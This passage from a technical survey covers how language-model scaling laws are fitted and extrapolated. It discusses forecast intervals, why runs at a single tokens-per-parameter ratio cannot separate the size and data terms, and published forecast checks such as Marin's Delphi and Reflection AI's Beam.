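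Even for the three-term law, the benefit of using intermediate checkpoints is uncertain. Li and colleagues found that they sometimes made the fit more stable, but that the effect was unreliable. When McLeish and colleagues kept only checkpoints from after 120 billion tokens, their exponent for model size rose by 0.055 under the three-term law, far less than under the boundary method described earlier. Fitting the whole surface therefore seems less sensitive to the choice of checkpoints.

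### Intervals around a forecast

A forecast should come with a range, which is usually computed with the bootstrap. A team draws runs at random from its own data, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with, then refits the curve and makes a new forecast. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the forecasts form the range. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026), for example, used 200 resamples and refitted the curve to each from scratch.

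The bootstrap works poorly on a short ladder. With five rungs, about 10% of resamples contain two or fewer different sizes, which cannot determine three constants. Another 48% contain exactly three sizes, so the curve passes through all of them. A better method is to add random errors of the size measured between seeds to the fitted curve and refit many times. In the worked example, errors of 0.01 nats give a forecast of 2.34 with a standard deviation of about 0.08.

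Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow because the optimizer stopped too early. Mlodozeniec and Frei recount that a 2024 re-analysis found this problem in the Chinchilla work, whose intervals were implausibly narrow.

A bootstrap also assumes that the formula is right, so its intervals can be misleading. In one test, Bryant and Liu fitted the three-term law to small networks that classify handwritten digits, then forecast the loss of the 10% of runs that used the most compute. The average error was 0.331 in the logarithm of the loss, with a bootstrap interval of 0.328 to 0.334. The resamples agreed closely because they all used the same unsuitable formula. The law suits these networks badly because the experiment reused limited data many times, which language-model ladders usually avoid.

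Standard intervals have the same weakness in extrapolation. They assume that the formula is correct and that the errors follow a normal distribution, and their width depends on how closely the curve fits the existing runs. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated losses modelled on the Pythia models and forecast beyond the range of the fit. Standard 95% intervals contained the held-out losses only 61% of the time. The paper shows that these intervals are too narrow whenever the extrapolation distance exceeds the scale of the errors in the original fit.

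Their alternative, conformal prediction, does not assume any particular distribution of errors. The team fits the curve to some of its runs and uses it to predict the losses of runs it set aside. It then measures the errors on those runs in the logarithm of the loss and makes the interval wide enough to cover the chosen share of them. In the simulation, intervals designed to cover 90% of the losses covered 89.7%. Bryant and Liu also use conformal prediction to put a range on forecasts from any fitted law.

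The result is encouraging, but it comes from synthetic data, and the method has two limits on a real ladder. A 90% interval requires setting aside at least nine runs, more than most ladders have in total, so the method suits sweeps with dozens of runs. The errors on those runs must also be representative of the errors in the forecast. Errors within the range of the fit are a poor guide to errors three orders of magnitude beyond it. The team should therefore set aside its largest runs and predict them from the smaller ones, because it will use the curve to extrapolate to larger models.

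## What runs at a single ratio cannot show

More seeds, a wider range of sizes and a better optimizer all reduce the error of a forecast at the ladder's ratio of tokens to parameters. None of them separates the loss due to the model's finite size from the loss due to its finite training, because the two fall together on a fixed-ratio ladder.

### One sum, many ways to split it

When the two exponents are equal, the three-term law at D = kN becomes

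L = E + ψ·N^(−α), where ψ = A + B·k^(−α)

The losses on the ladder determine ψ, α and E but not A and B, since any A and B that give the same ψ fit every rung equally well. The table compares two such pairs, both with α = 0.31 and E = 1.69. At 20 tokens per parameter, each gives ψ = 537. The losses in the table are for a model with 400 million parameters.

| Tokens per parameter | Loss with A = 300, B = 600 | Loss with A = 142, B = 1,000 |
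|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.38 | 3.73 |
| 20 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 200 | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| 2,000 | 2.46 | 2.20 |
| Best ratio under this law | 9.4 | 543 |

The two laws agree, apart from rounding, at 20 tokens per parameter for a model of any size, so a longer ladder at that ratio would not distinguish them. Their best ratios, 9.4 and 543 tokens per parameter, differ by a factor of 58. By the cosh formula, a team that trained at 543 when 9.4 was best would use 3.3 times the compute it needed.

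A single-ratio ladder therefore only supports forecasts for larger models at the same ratio. The two laws in the table give the same forecast for a 70-billion-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter, but different forecasts for one trained at a higher ratio.

The same ambiguity affects changes to the recipe. Suppose a change lowers ψ by 5% on a ladder at 20 tokens per parameter, and the first law in the table is the true one. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the change would cut the reducible loss by 7.5% if it acted only on A and by 1.8% if it acted only on B. The ladder gives the same losses in both cases, so a team that overtrains its production models cannot use it to determine which cut to expect.

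### When the exponents differ slightly

If α and β differ, the two terms fall at different rates, but this gives the fit very little information for separating them. The ratio between the terms changes along the ladder as N^(α−β). Under the published Chinchilla constants, that is N^0.06, so the ratio changes by only 18% between 50 and 800 million parameters.

If A is halved, B is raised by 45%, and the floor is lowered from 1.69 to 1.62, none of the losses on the five-rung ladder described earlier changes by more than about 0.004 nats, well below the scatter of real sweeps. But at 200 tokens per parameter, the predicted loss of the 400-million-parameter model drops by 0.15 nats, and the best ratio at 10²⁰ FLOPs rises from 40 to about 1,200. At the ladder's own ratio, the predicted loss of a 70-billion-parameter model changes by only 0.04 nats, although that model takes more than 7,000 times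 the compute of the top rung.

In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, a 2026 paper first posted in May and later revised, Joshua Kricheli and colleagues, mostly at Syracuse University, work out how fast the problem grows as the exponents approach each other. Their argument starts from how much each predicted loss changes when one constant changes:

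1. Raising A by one unit raises the predicted loss of a rung by N^(−α).
2. Raising B by one unit raises it by k^(−β)·N^(−β), which equals k^(−β)·N^(−α) × N^(α−β).
3. The two effects are therefore proportional to each other from rung to rung, except for the factor N^(α−β). When the gap ε = |α − β| is small, that factor is about 1 ± ε·ln N, so the part of B's effect that A cannot imitate is proportional to ε.
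4. A least-squares fit squares these effects, so the curvature of the error surface in its flattest direction is proportional to ε².

The condition number for A and B thus grows as 1/ε², so halving the gap between the exponents quadruples it. At the Chinchilla gap of 0.06, Kricheli and colleagues calculate a condition number of 1,000 to 10,000 for a single-ratio ladder of 14 sizes. When the exponents and the floor are also fitted, the confidence interval for A becomes about 10,000 times as wide as the one for ψ. Their proof guarantees much less than that at this gap, so the figure depends on their numerical calculation.

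Changing the formula or the error measure does not help, because the proof also covers three other scaling laws, including that of Kaplan and colleagues, as well as weighted fits and fits to the logarithm of the loss. Adding a term for the interaction between N and D makes the problem worse, because on a single ratio that term is nearly proportional to the other two. If both exponents are exactly 1/3, as *Neural Scaling Universality* argues, a single-ratio ladder contains no information about the split.

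### A fan of ratios against a grid

Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 transformers, with 5 to 77 million parameters, on five text collections: the web crawls C4 and RedPajama, Wikipedia, the synthetic textbooks of Cosmopedia, and the scientific papers of peS2o. They compared two ways of choosing the runs. In the first, which they call collinear, they trained ten model sizes at each of 12 ratios from 1 to 5 tokens per parameter, so the runs form a narrow fan of lines on a chart of tokens against parameters. In the second, they trained ten model sizes on each of 12 amounts of data, from about 10 to 276 million tokens, so the runs form a rectangular grid.

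They fitted four scaling laws to each set of runs and predicted the losses of held-out models that were larger or trained on more data. The average R², the share of the variation in the held-out losses that the predictions account for, was 0.837 for the fan and 0.932 for the grid. The typical error was 0.237 for the fan and 0.156 for the grid. On the runs used for fitting, the fan had the higher R², 0.985 compared with 0.953 for the grid, so a close fit to a narrow set of runs did not indicate good predictions outside it.

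The grid gave the better prediction in 1,460 of 1,500 comparisons (97.3%). These comparisons are far from independent, because they cover 50 combinations of text collection, scaling law and number of passes through the data, each fitted 30 times to the same trained models with different random seeds for the optimizer. The result is still consistent across combinations, with the grid having the lower average error in 49 of the 50.

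The choice of runs also changed how the fitted best model size grew with compute. On Wikipedia, after three passes through the data, it grew as C^0.36 in the fit to the fan and as C^0.68 in the fit to the grid. For every tenfold increase in compute, the best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore nearly doubles under the fan's exponent and falls by more than half under the grid's. The grid's exponent is not reliable either, because the grid fit put the loss floor at zero, which is impossible for natural text.

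### How far the result carries

The fan is not a single-ratio ladder. The paper proves that a grid predicts better than one ratio when the exponents are close and the law has the right form, but for two or more ratios the evidence is experimental. The most direct result for a single ratio comes from one combination, the law of Kaplan and colleagues fitted to one pass through RedPajama. Its average R² was −1.35, which means the predictions were worse than guessing the mean. That combination also has the largest gap between fan and grid, and Kricheli and colleagues attribute its errors to the shape of the law rather than to collinearity.

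The two designs also differ in the range of ratios they cover, which is fivefold for the fan and roughly 0.2 to 55 tokens per parameter for the grid. Many of the held-out models have unusual ratios, which favors the grid. The grid won 98.7% of comparisons on models beyond its data axis. It won 72.1% on models that continue the fan, which is the relevant case for a team that only wants to extend its ladder. In that case, the two designs were about level on Wikipedia and RedPajama, where the grid won 48.3% and 50.3%.

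The advantage shrank when the researchers matched the number of runs. They compared each of the 4,095 possible subsets of the 12 ratios with a grid of the same number of runs, and kept only the cases where their criterion predicted that the fan would perform poorly.

| Comparison | Share won by the grid |
|---|---|
| Full fan against full grid | 97.3% |
| Matched runs, law of Kaplan and colleagues | 80.6% |
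| Matched runs, three-term law | 68.5% |
| Matched runs, Droppo–Elibol law | 57.4% |
| Ratios of 10 to 15, three-term law on Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| Ten public releases of training losses | 50% |

For the three-term law, the matched grid won 77% to 88% of comparisons on C4, RedPajama and Wikipedia, but only 52% on Cosmopedia and 47% on peS2o. The Droppo–Elibol law, first proposed for speech models, showed a similar pattern. The test at 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the range closest to nanochat's ladder, had only 30 comparisons, and its interval of 45.5% to 78.1% includes 50%.

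Theory does not explain these matched results well. At the Chinchilla constants, the grid had a lower calculated prediction variance in 626 of 628 comparisons with a single ratio, as the proof would suggest. In comparisons with two or more ratios, the grid's variance was lower in only 5%, yet the grid won most of the actual comparisons. Something other than collinearity, such as the wider range of ratios or a misfit of the law, must account for many of those wins.

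The ten public releases come from nine studies. Five of the releases contain fully trained models, 984 in all, and on those five the grid won 47% of comparisons. These results are the closest to models of practical size, and they show no general advantage for the grid. Where only the grid met the criterion for separating A from B, it won 53% to 76% of comparisons. Few of the subsets above a billion parameters provide a sharp test, because none of them lies on a single ratio.

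The small size of the models is another reason for caution. Kricheli and colleagues count the vocabulary tables in N, and their tokenizer has 100,277 entries, so each unit of width adds 100,277 parameters to a table. If their transformers have 12 layers of 12d² parameters each, where d is the width, and use one table as both input embeddings and output head, that table holds about 94% of the parameters in the smallest model and 60% in the largest. With two separate tables, the shares are 98% and 82%, and with fewer layers they are higher. N grows 15-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but with one table the parameters in the layers grow almost 100-fold. An exponent fitted to that N therefore describes a different kind of growth from the one in a ladder of billion-parameter models, where the tables hold a small share of the parameters.

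Mathematically, runs at a single ratio determine A and B poorly when the exponents are nearly equal, whatever the size of the models. It is still unclear how much a two-dimensional grid improves predictions compared with runs at several nearby ratios, at the scales that matter in practice.

### Two ratios far apart

A second ratio resolves the ambiguity because it supplies a second sum. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the fitted sums at ratios k₁ and k₂, then

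B = (ψ₁ − ψ₂) ÷ (k₁^(−α) − k₂^(−α))

and A follows from either sum. The denominator grows as the ratios move apart, so the same noise in the two sums causes a smaller error in B. At α = 0.31, it is 0.076 for ratios of 20 and 40, and 0.239 for 20 and 400, so the error in B is about a third as large with the wider pair.

Kricheli and colleagues turn this into a criterion to check before training. If the lower ratio is 20, keeping the condition number at or below 100 requires a higher ratio at least 13 to 20 times as large, depending on β. Their example has 20 runs, split evenly between ratios of 20 and 400, with the same range of model sizes at each. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail the criterion. Adding ratios in between gives little more information about A and B, though it can help detect that the law has the wrong shape.

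The criterion is only a screen, because it assumes that N^(α−β) is close to 1. Across 432 two-ratio designs, the exact condition number was between 0.06 and 3.4 times the approximate one. For ratios of 20 and 100 on the team's ten smallest sizes, the exact value is 80, so that design meets the target after all. Kricheli and colleagues advise calculating the exact condition number from the planned sizes and token counts, which requires only the columns N^(−α) and D^(−β). They derived the recipe from theory, and their ladders did not include a pair of ratios as far apart as 20 and 400.

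The same calculation for the five-rung ladder described earlier, using the Chinchilla exponents, shows what the second ratio achieves and how much compute it requires. Percentages are relative to the compute of the original ladder.

| Runs | Condition number for A and B | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Five rungs at 20 tokens per parameter | about 1,600 | none |
| The same, plus the two smallest sizes at 400 | about 30 | 29% |
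| The same, plus the three smallest sizes at 400 | about 28 | 123% |
| The same, plus all five sizes at 400 | not calculated | 2,000% |

Repeating the whole ladder at 400 tokens per parameter takes 20 times its compute, but the smallest models supply most of the information. Two sizes are too few to check the shape of the curve, though. When the exponents are equal, separating all five constants takes at least three sizes at each of two ratios. Adding a few even smaller models would reduce the compute needed but introduce the risks of using very small models.

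Moving to a lower ratio would take even less compute. Training all five rungs at 2 tokens per parameter would add only 10% to the compute, and the denominator in the formula for B would be 0.41. But a 50-million-parameter model would then train on only 100 million tokens, which is about 190 steps at nanochat's batch size. Losses so early in training often depart from the law, which is why Choshen and colleagues discard early checkpoints. Whether the second ratio is higher or lower, a team must adjust the batch size, learning rate and weight decay for it. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best averaging window for weight decay depends on the ratio, so without these adjustments, some of the difference between the two ratios would come from mistuning.

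Even a good design leaves some uncertainty. Under the first law in the table of A and B, two 400-million-parameter runs at ratios of 20 and 400 differ in loss by 0.31 nats. An error of 0.01 nats in each loss makes B uncertain by about 5% and the best ratio by about 30%, assuming the floor and the exponent are known exactly. A 30% error in the ratio wastes very little compute, but with errors of 0.05 nats, a single pair of runs would not be enough.

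Some of the five constants can be poorly determined even when the condition number for A and B is low. For the pair of ratios 20 and 400, the condition number of the whole fit is still many orders of magnitude above 100, because changes in the other constants can offset changes in the exponents and the floor.

A team that has already run an equal-compute sweep may not need new runs, because a sweep already varies the ratio widely at each budget. In a joint fit, the sweep can separate the constants and the ladder can extend the range of compute. The Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, easily meet the criterion of Kricheli and colleagues. Kricheli and colleagues screened 206 candidate papers and found 24 that fitted a law in both N and D to runs whose ratios could be recovered. Of those 24, 13 failed the criterion, including the OLMo ladder, with ratios from 20 to 200, and DataDecide,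 a project that compares training datasets, with a single ratio of 100. Most failed by less than a factor of four, which Kricheli and colleagues interpret as a weakly determined split and not an unusable fit.

Training models across the full range of sizes and token counts takes far more compute. The second part of *Predictable Scale*, which introduced the Farseer runs, used about 1,000 models and roughly 3 million GPU hours, with model size N and token count D each rising in steps of √2. In these runs, the benefit of adding data, measured as the drop in loss when D rises by a factor of √2, depended on N as well as D, which runs at only two ratios could easily miss. In the three-term law, this benefit depends on D alone. A single-ratio ladder cannot test that assumption because it has only one token count per size.

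### Dropping the split

The opposite remedy is to stop estimating A and B. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared a law that uses only compute with one that uses N and D separately. They predicted how often models solve mathematics problems in a given number of attempts, fitting the negative logarithm of the success rate as others fit the loss. They used several checkpoints of each model in the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

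The law in N and D fit the observed results more closely than the compute-only law. But it was no better at predicting the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less, which is the task that matters for a ladder. For up to 100 attempts per problem, the compute-only law's error settled at about 10% once the fit included checkpoints within a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller checkpoints, the errors were larger and the fitted constants were unstable. The law in N and D needed models about as close to the target.

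Schaeffer and colleagues tested a third predictor, the probability that a model assigns to a worked reference solution. Its fitted constants were stable with models that used up to 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its predictions were no more accurate overall. It applies only to benchmarks that come with such solutions.

They prove that the two laws are compatible. If a team always divides its compute optimally between N and D, the law in N and D becomes a power law in compute plus the same floor, with exponent αβ/(α+β), which is 0.154 for the published Chinchilla exponents. At a fixed ratio, the exponent eventually falls toward half the smaller of α and β, or 0.14, because the term that shrinks more slowly dominates. Models are far from that limit even at 70 billion parameters, where the effective exponent calculated earlier is still 0.150. When α and β are equal, their formula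 for the extra loss of a misallocated run reduces to the cosh formula.

The experiment used only one model family, 128 problems from each of two benchmarks, and intermediate checkpoints instead of finished models. It measured success rates, not the pretraining loss that a ladder normally uses. Its result still agrees with the mathematics of the single-ratio case, where Kricheli and colleagues themselves recommend fitting only ψ, α and E. The two groups disagree about what to do when a team wants more than a forecast. A team cannot use a compute-only law to choose a ratio or to predict the loss of an overtrained model.

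How much that matters depends on how wrong the chosen ratio could be. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) argue that practitioners can still rely on the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues, despite its wide confidence intervals and the disagreements between the three methods behind it. That is plausible for estimates based on hundreds of runs at widely varying ratios, since small errors in the ratio waste little compute. But the argument does not support a ratio calculated from a single-ratio ladder, because constants that fit the ladder equally well can put the optimum at 9 or at 543 tokens per parameter.

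## Tests of forecasts against larger runs

In the strictest test of a ladder, the team fits a curve to small runs, writes down a forecast, and only then trains the larger model by the same recipe. In a weaker test, the team holds back the largest run from a finished set, which leaves room to adjust the formula until its forecast matches that run.

### Two tests from 2024

In 2024 a group of researchers trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections. They fitted laws that extrapolate in both model size and the ratio of tokens to parameters, then forecast the validation loss of two runs from experiments that used 300 times less compute. One run trained 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, a ratio of 20. The other trained 1.4 billion parameters on 900 billion tokens, a ratio 32 times as high. The two runs used similar amounts of compute, 5.7 ×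 10²¹ and 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, estimated as six times parameters times tokens. A ladder at 20 tokens per parameter could have forecast only the first run. That run is also the largest of the 104, so this looks like the weaker kind of test.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, built the OLMo ladder to forecast the benchmark accuracy of two larger models. Forecasting accuracy takes an extra step after forecasting the loss. The ladder's models have 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the ladder used about 1% of the compute of the two target models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The targets have 571 and 385 tokens per parameter, while the ladder's ratios stop at 200, so the forecast extrapolates in ratio as well as size. If the largest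 ladder model was trained at the highest ratio, the targets used about 80 and 190 times its compute.

### Delphi

Delphi, which Marin released in May 2026, is the most demanding public test of a loss forecast described here. Marin trained equal-compute sweeps at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards and fitted a scaling law to the smaller ones. Before the result was known, it published a forecast for a run of 10²³ FLOPs, about 300 times the largest budget in the fit. The final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast. Marin also trained models at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs, outside the fit, and repeated the held-out sizes with several random seeds.

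Marin picked the best model size at each Delphi compute budget and did not fix the ratio of tokens to parameters in advance, so Delphi is not quite a ladder in the sense used so far. According to Marin, the 10²³ model has 24.96 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, or 25 tokens per parameter. The 6.7-billion-parameter Delphi model described earlier had about one token per parameter. It comes from a sweep over model sizes and is larger than the best size for its compute. At 25 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of only 1.4 billion parameters.

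The forecast extrapolates both the loss curve and the rule that sets the learning rate. Delphi combines the norm-preserving Adam described earlier with a Complete(d)P-style rule, which corrects for training length by multiplying the rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is a reference length of 2.5 billion tokens. The largest run is 251 times as long as the reference, so the rule cuts its rate to 19% of the reference value. Complete(d)P's own exponent of 0.5 would have cut it to 6%. The choice of exponent therefore changes the largest model's learning rate by a factor of three, and nobody could tune the rate at that size.

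The largest model's final loss was almost on the curve, which is evidence for both the learning-rate rule and the fitted law. If the rule had drifted away from the best learning rate, the loss would have been above the curve. If the loss had missed the curve, Marin would have needed more runs to find out whether the rule or the law was wrong.

Part of the accuracy was probably luck. At a loss of about 2.25 nats, an error of 0.2% is 0.0045 nats, while Czech and colleagues found a scatter of 0.01 to 0.05 in real sweeps. In the worked example from the section on fitting, a forecast 2.5 orders of magnitude past three rungs has a standard deviation of about seven times the error in one loss, so a forecast error of 0.0045 nats would be typical only if each fitted loss were accurate to about 0.0006 nats. Delphi's sweeps give more accurate forecasts than three single runs because the fit averages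 over several models at each budget, but it would be surprising if every forecast by this method came within 0.2%.

For its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin reused the text mixture and AdamW schedule that had worked at 8 billion parameters. Most of the recipe transferred, but the loss became unstable after 70,000 to 80,000 steps. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team had more or less guessed the settings and fixed the instability mainly by normalizing the queries and keys in attention. A curve fitted to smaller, stable runs could not have predicted the instability, though the episode does not show how large such a curve's forecast error would have been. Delphi's architecture normalizes queries and keys from the start.

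Marin has also used the Delphi models to forecast a second stage of training, in which a finished model continues on a data mixture with more mathematics. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits a separate curve for each mixture and learning rate to models of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and compares the forecasts with runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs. Users can drop the largest models from the fit with a slider. Dropping the largest one makes the forecasts for the held-out runs worse, and the fit breaks down as more are dropped.

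### Forecasts for mixture-of-experts models

Marin next forecast the loss of a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 before launch and that the run achieved a lower one. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the result was within 1% of the forecast, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.252.

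A result better than forecast is still a forecast error. If the curve is too pessimistic, the team may cancel a large run that was worth its cost, or credit a late change to the recipe with a gain that appears only because the forecast was too low. Poor tuning of one of the ladder's larger models can make the curve too pessimistic.

The table compares this run with Marin's other recent forecasts and with Reflection AI's Beam. Compute for the last two is estimated as 6ND, using active parameters.

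| Run | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOPs) | Result against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, largest model | 25 billion | 628 billion | 25 | 1.0 × 10²³ | within 0.2% |
| Marin 129B | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 63 | 1.0 × 10²³ | better, by less than 1% |
| Marin Snowball | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 5,000 | 1.2 × 10²³ | within 1% |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 780 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | on course in September 2026 |
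| Beam | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 1,020 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | matched |

*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, which has 67 billion total parameters, as Marin's first overtrained mixture-of-experts model. Snowball's result extends the evidence to a token-to-parameter ratio 200 times Delphi's. It also shows why loss forecasts do not carry over from one text mixture to another. Dial notes that Snowball trained on more code, which is easier to predict, so its loss cannot be compared directly with that of the 129-billion-parameter model.

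Marin's most ambitious forecast was for its 535-billion-parameter run. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, published the forecast in September 2026 in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*. The forecast is a score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts varied held-out text, and is based on runs 300 times smaller. The announcement calls it a lower bound on performance because the team meant to improve the model during training. Hall wrote in the same week that the run was following its predictions.

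The run finished on 5 November 2026. Dial lists two changes to the data mixture during the run and two increases in the length of text the model reads at once, from 4,000 tokens to 65,000. Any gap between the final score and the forecast therefore combines the curve's error with the effects of those changes. A one-sided forecast is also easier to satisfy, because any score better than the bound agrees with it, even if the curve was far too cautious.

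### Beam's ladder

Of these projects, Reflection AI's comes closest to a fixed-ratio ladder. The team trained every tier with the same number of tokens per active parameter and the same ratio of width to depth. The tiers ranged from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, while the final model had 23.4 billion. For each validation dataset, the team fitted the same one-variable law as before, a power law with a floor.

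The team checked its forecasts in stages. Occasionally it combined many proposed changes, trained the next-largest tier with them, and adopted the combination as the new baseline if the result agreed with the projection. This exposed interactions between changes before the final run and gave the team several small tests of the curve.

Beam trained on its code data 2.3 times on average and its science and engineering data 2.1 times. A small tier needs far fewer tokens, so on the same mixture it would have trained almost entirely on fresh text, an advantage the final model did not have. Reflection AI therefore made the data available to each tier proportional to its training length, which kept the number of passes through each source about the same on every tier.

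Reflection AI says that its final model matched its predicted performance on held-out code and web text, and that the recipe scaled predictably over four orders of magnitude in compute. It reports the match in words and a plot, without a percentage, so the result can't be compared directly with Marin's. The four orders of magnitude cover the whole ladder, while the last step, from a 6-billion-parameter tier to the final model, increased compute only about 15 times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty in a fitted exponent widens a forecast with the logarithm of the distance extrapolated. On that scale, Beam's last step was about half as long as Delphi's.

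Reflection AI found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters, and most rungs in the low-compute ladders described earlier are smaller than that. The threshold may be lower for a simpler recipe, because Beam has a very high ratio of tokens to parameters, its active parameters are only a small part of the model, and the team was looking for small gains.

### What an error of 1% hides

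Stating forecast errors as percentages of the total loss makes forecasts look more accurate than they are, because most of the loss is the irreducible floor. For the 2.252 forecast, the table shows an error as a share of the reducible loss under three assumed floors. The last two columns convert the error into compute, using an exponent of 0.15.

| Assumed floor (nats) | Reducible loss | Share of it in a 1% error | Compute equivalent of 1% | Compute equivalent of 0.2% |
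|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.75 | 3% | 22% | 4% |
| 1.69 | 0.56 | 4% | 30% | 5% |
| 1.90 | 0.35 | 6% | 51% | 9% |

An error of 1% is thus equivalent to between a fifth and a half of the training compute. A forecast within 1% is accurate enough to decide whether to launch a large run. But many of the recipe changes that teams test on ladders produce gains smaller than this error, so the forecast cannot show whether such a change produced its gain at full scale.

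It is fairer to compare the forecast error with the predicted fall in loss than with the total loss. With a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.15, a loss of 2.25 at 10²³ FLOPs implies a loss of about 3.03 at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The predicted fall was therefore 0.78 nats, and an error of 0.2% of the total loss is about 0.6% of that fall. Delphi's forecast is still very accurate by this measure.

### Which runs get forecasts

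The teams behind all of these large runs chose their recipes partly because they scaled smoothly. Dial writes that a public forecast means something only if the team tunes it carefully and launches an architecture it trusts to scale predictably. For the 535-billion-parameter run, the team required a larger expected advantage from any design that departed far from the two earlier mixture-of-experts models, because there was less evidence that it would be stable. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the forecasts were tested on the recipes most likely to meet them.

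Small errors within one recipe also don't show that a forecast will hold for another recipe. Hall reports that the 129-billion-parameter model was 6.7 times as efficient, in theoretical compute, as the dense Delphi recipe. With a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.15, that gain lowers the loss at 10²³ FLOPs by about 0.19 nats, or 8% of the total. A forecast from the old curve would therefore have missed by many times Marin's error with a new one. Forecasts have the same problem when the data changes. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this with a method for translating losses on one dataset into losses on another. Its predictions held at 20 times the largest compute used for fitting, a much shorter extrapolation than Delphi's.

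Failed forecasts are harder to find in public than successful ones. Marin's forecasts offer the best protection against selective reporting because the team commits to a number and streams the training run live. Elsewhere, a team that misses its forecast can fix the recipe, fit a new curve and report only the final match. Yandex is a partial exception because it reported its unstable preliminary run, described earlier.

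Dial describes problems the team found before launch that could make a forecast fail even if the fitted curve is sound. In one small model, the embedding table trained normally under the norm-preserving optimizer, and its largest gradient spike was about 6 times the median. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 1.2 increased the largest spike to about 60 times the median, and a factor of 1.4 increased it to about 700 times. The loss also blew up in heavily overtrained runs after the team removed a small penalty on the size of the output scores. A ladder that trains every rung near 20 tokens per parameter would not include such runs.

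The best evidence from recipes that nobody chose for their predictability is still the analysis of published model families by Choshen and colleagues, where the typical forecast error was 4%. Some of those families changed their settings from one size to the next, and few were built as ladders. Marin's forecasts had errors of 1% or less. The difference is a rough measure of how much careful transfer rules and consistent training reduce the error, though the two sets of forecasts also differ in other ways, including how far they extrapolate.

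### From loss to benchmark scores

Unlike the loss, benchmark scores do not follow a smooth power law. Delphi's models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOPs score near chance or zero on MMLU, the programming benchmark HumanEval and the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K. Over the same range, the probabilities that the models give to correct answers rise steadily.

In a multiple-choice test, a model scores a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. Suppose a small model always gives the first option a probability of 0.40. On questions where another option is correct, training might raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.15 to 0.35, but the model would still choose the first option every time and score 25%. Once the correct answer passes 0.40, the score rises quickly. Real questions differ in difficulty and pass the threshold at different model sizes,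 so the average score follows an S-shaped curve.

The effect is stronger for long answers, because one wrong step can spoil the whole answer. If a solution needs 100 correct tokens in a row, and the loss on each is ℓ, the probability of producing all of them is e^(−100ℓ).

| Loss per token | Probability of each token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.905 | less than 0.01% |
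| 0.05 | 0.951 | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.980 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 37% |

Halving the loss from 0.10 to 0.05 leaves the score near zero, but halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 23 points. The example ignores that a problem usually has many acceptable solutions, but it shows why a small model's score can hide real progress.

Two-step forecasts get around this. First, the team extrapolates a smooth measure, sometimes called a soft metric, from small models to the target size. For multiple-choice tests, Delphi uses the log-probability of the answer options, and for tasks where the model writes out its answer, it uses the bits per byte of a reference answer. The second step converts the soft metric x into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function such as

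accuracy = c + (m − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−s(x − x₀)))

where c is the chance level, m is the highest attainable score, x₀ is the midpoint and s sets the steepness.

Fitting the second step requires models on the rising part of the curve. Delphi's forecast for its largest model used only models up to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which were all on the flat part, where the scores carry almost no information about x₀ or s. Marin therefore fitted the sigmoid to a pool of models from outside the suite. This assumes that a given soft score corresponds to the same accuracy in Delphi as in the outside models. Research across many model families gives the assumption some support. It found that apparently sudden improvements follow a smooth sigmoid and that families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. A family trained on unusual data could still depart from the common curve, and its forecast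 would then be wrong even if the predicted loss were accurate.

Bhagia and colleagues fitted a two-step forecast to their own ladder. The first step predicts an intermediate loss on each task from the size of the model and its training data, and the second predicts accuracy from that loss. They used two steps because ordinary power laws for the loss did not describe task performance well. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both larger models were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy. On four other tasks, the average error was 6.9 points. The tasks that were harder to forecast tended to have more variable scores, which make the second step difficult to fit.

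An accurate soft metric does not guarantee an accurate score. In the table above, forecasting a loss of 0.011 when the true value is 0.010 lowers the forecast score from 37% to 33%. The same 10% error at a loss of 0.05 changes the score by less than half a point. Errors therefore change the score most on the steep part of the curve. Forecasts are also most useful there, because a team can already guess the scores of models near the bottom or the top.

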